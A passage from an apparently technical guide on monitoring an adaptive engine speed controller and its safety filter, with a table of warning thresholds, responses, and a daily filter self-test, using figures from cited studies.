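No test stage covers years of use. Picerno and colleagues note that their engine models cannot simulate the ageing of components, and neither can many other simulators. The owner therefore has to agree in advance which changes in the records require action.

| Sign | Threshold on the example engine | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects more commands | Twice the usual share over a week, in any load band | Stop the learning and compare the controller with its last approved version |
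| Score and measured outcome move apart | V up by 1% over a month while the metered return falls by 1% | Restore the last approved version and check the coefficients in V |
| A tuned setting stays near its bound | Gain below 35 or above 95 for an hour | Freeze the gain at 40 and test the valve and speed sensors |
| Operation crowds a limit | Peak above 1.092 after a loss of load of 0.8 | Lower the operating limit to 1.04 and time the valve |

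Every response makes the engine safer or stops a change, so the operator on shift can act without waiting for approval. The thresholds suit only this engine. A real owner should set thresholds from the normal variation recorded while the controller has limited authority, or the alarms will sound so often that people ignore them.

Filter corrections need to be counted separately for each load band because an overall average can hide a serious problem in one band. If the filter corrects half of all commands at very light load, and the engine spends 4 per cent of its time there, those corrections raise the overall figure by only two percentage points. The size of each correction also matters, since a few large ones may be more serious than many tiny ones.

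A controller's score can improve while something else gets worse. In Kampmeier and colleagues' results, the best policy scored −570.6, slightly better than the standard controller's −574.9, and produced less nitrogen oxide but more soot. The gains on the other terms outweighed the penalty for soot. The owner should decide whether that is acceptable, but somebody who watched only the score would not know there was a decision to make. On the example engine, the metered return should come from fuel bills, sales and maintenance costs that the controller never receives.

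A gain that stays near its bound suggests that the bound is preventing the tuning rule from moving it further. The valve may have slowed, a sensor may have an offset, or the range may be wrong. Widening the range at once would remove the warning without fixing the cause. Engineers can reasonably hold the gain at 40 while they investigate, because that value can handle a full loss of load and stays stable even with the slowed valve considered earlier. The weights of a neural network have no such meaningful bounds, so for a learned policy the engineers should instead watch how often its correction reaches the maximum of 0.15.

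Crowding is the hardest sign to interpret, because a controller that maximises V will spend most of its time at 1.05 even when everything works. With a corrected objective whose maximum is at 1.00, an hour at 1.04 would be a clear warning. When the controller maximises V, the peak after each loss of load is more informative. If the valve's closing time grows from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, that peak rises from 1.09 to about 1.097. The engine still does not trip, but nearly all of its margin has gone. Until someone repairs the valve, lowering the limit to 1.04 brings the peak back down to about 1.087.

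### When the filter records no corrections

A month without corrections can mean that the filter checked every command and found nothing wrong, or that it checked nothing. In the Aachen trial, the monitor was off during the change to ethanol, so it could not have recorded any interventions, although the policy was still breaking the pressure limit. The log therefore has to show whether the filter was checking commands.

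A filter can also fail while it appears to be running. Suppose the speed reading freezes at 1.00 while the load is 0.8. The filter then allows any torque up to 1.10, whatever the true speed. If the controller commands a torque of 1.10 when the true speed is 1.05, the engine reaches its shutdown speed in half a second, and the filter records no correction because it has not made one.

A learner that is getting better at staying within the limits needs fewer corrections as training goes on, as the one in Aachen did. If the number of corrections drops to zero between one hour and the next, with no change in load or target speed, the cause is more probably a bypass, a frozen sensor or a broken log.

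The engineers can check the filter by sending it a test command every day, with its output briefly disconnected from the valve while the fallback runs the engine. Given a speed of 1.04, a load of 0.8 and a command of 1.0, the filter should return 0.86 and record the correction. If it returns 1.0, the engine should stay on the fallback, and the engineers should treat all running since the last successful test as unfiltered. This does not test the sensors, so a separate check should compare the three speed readings and raise an alarm if any of them stops fluctuating.
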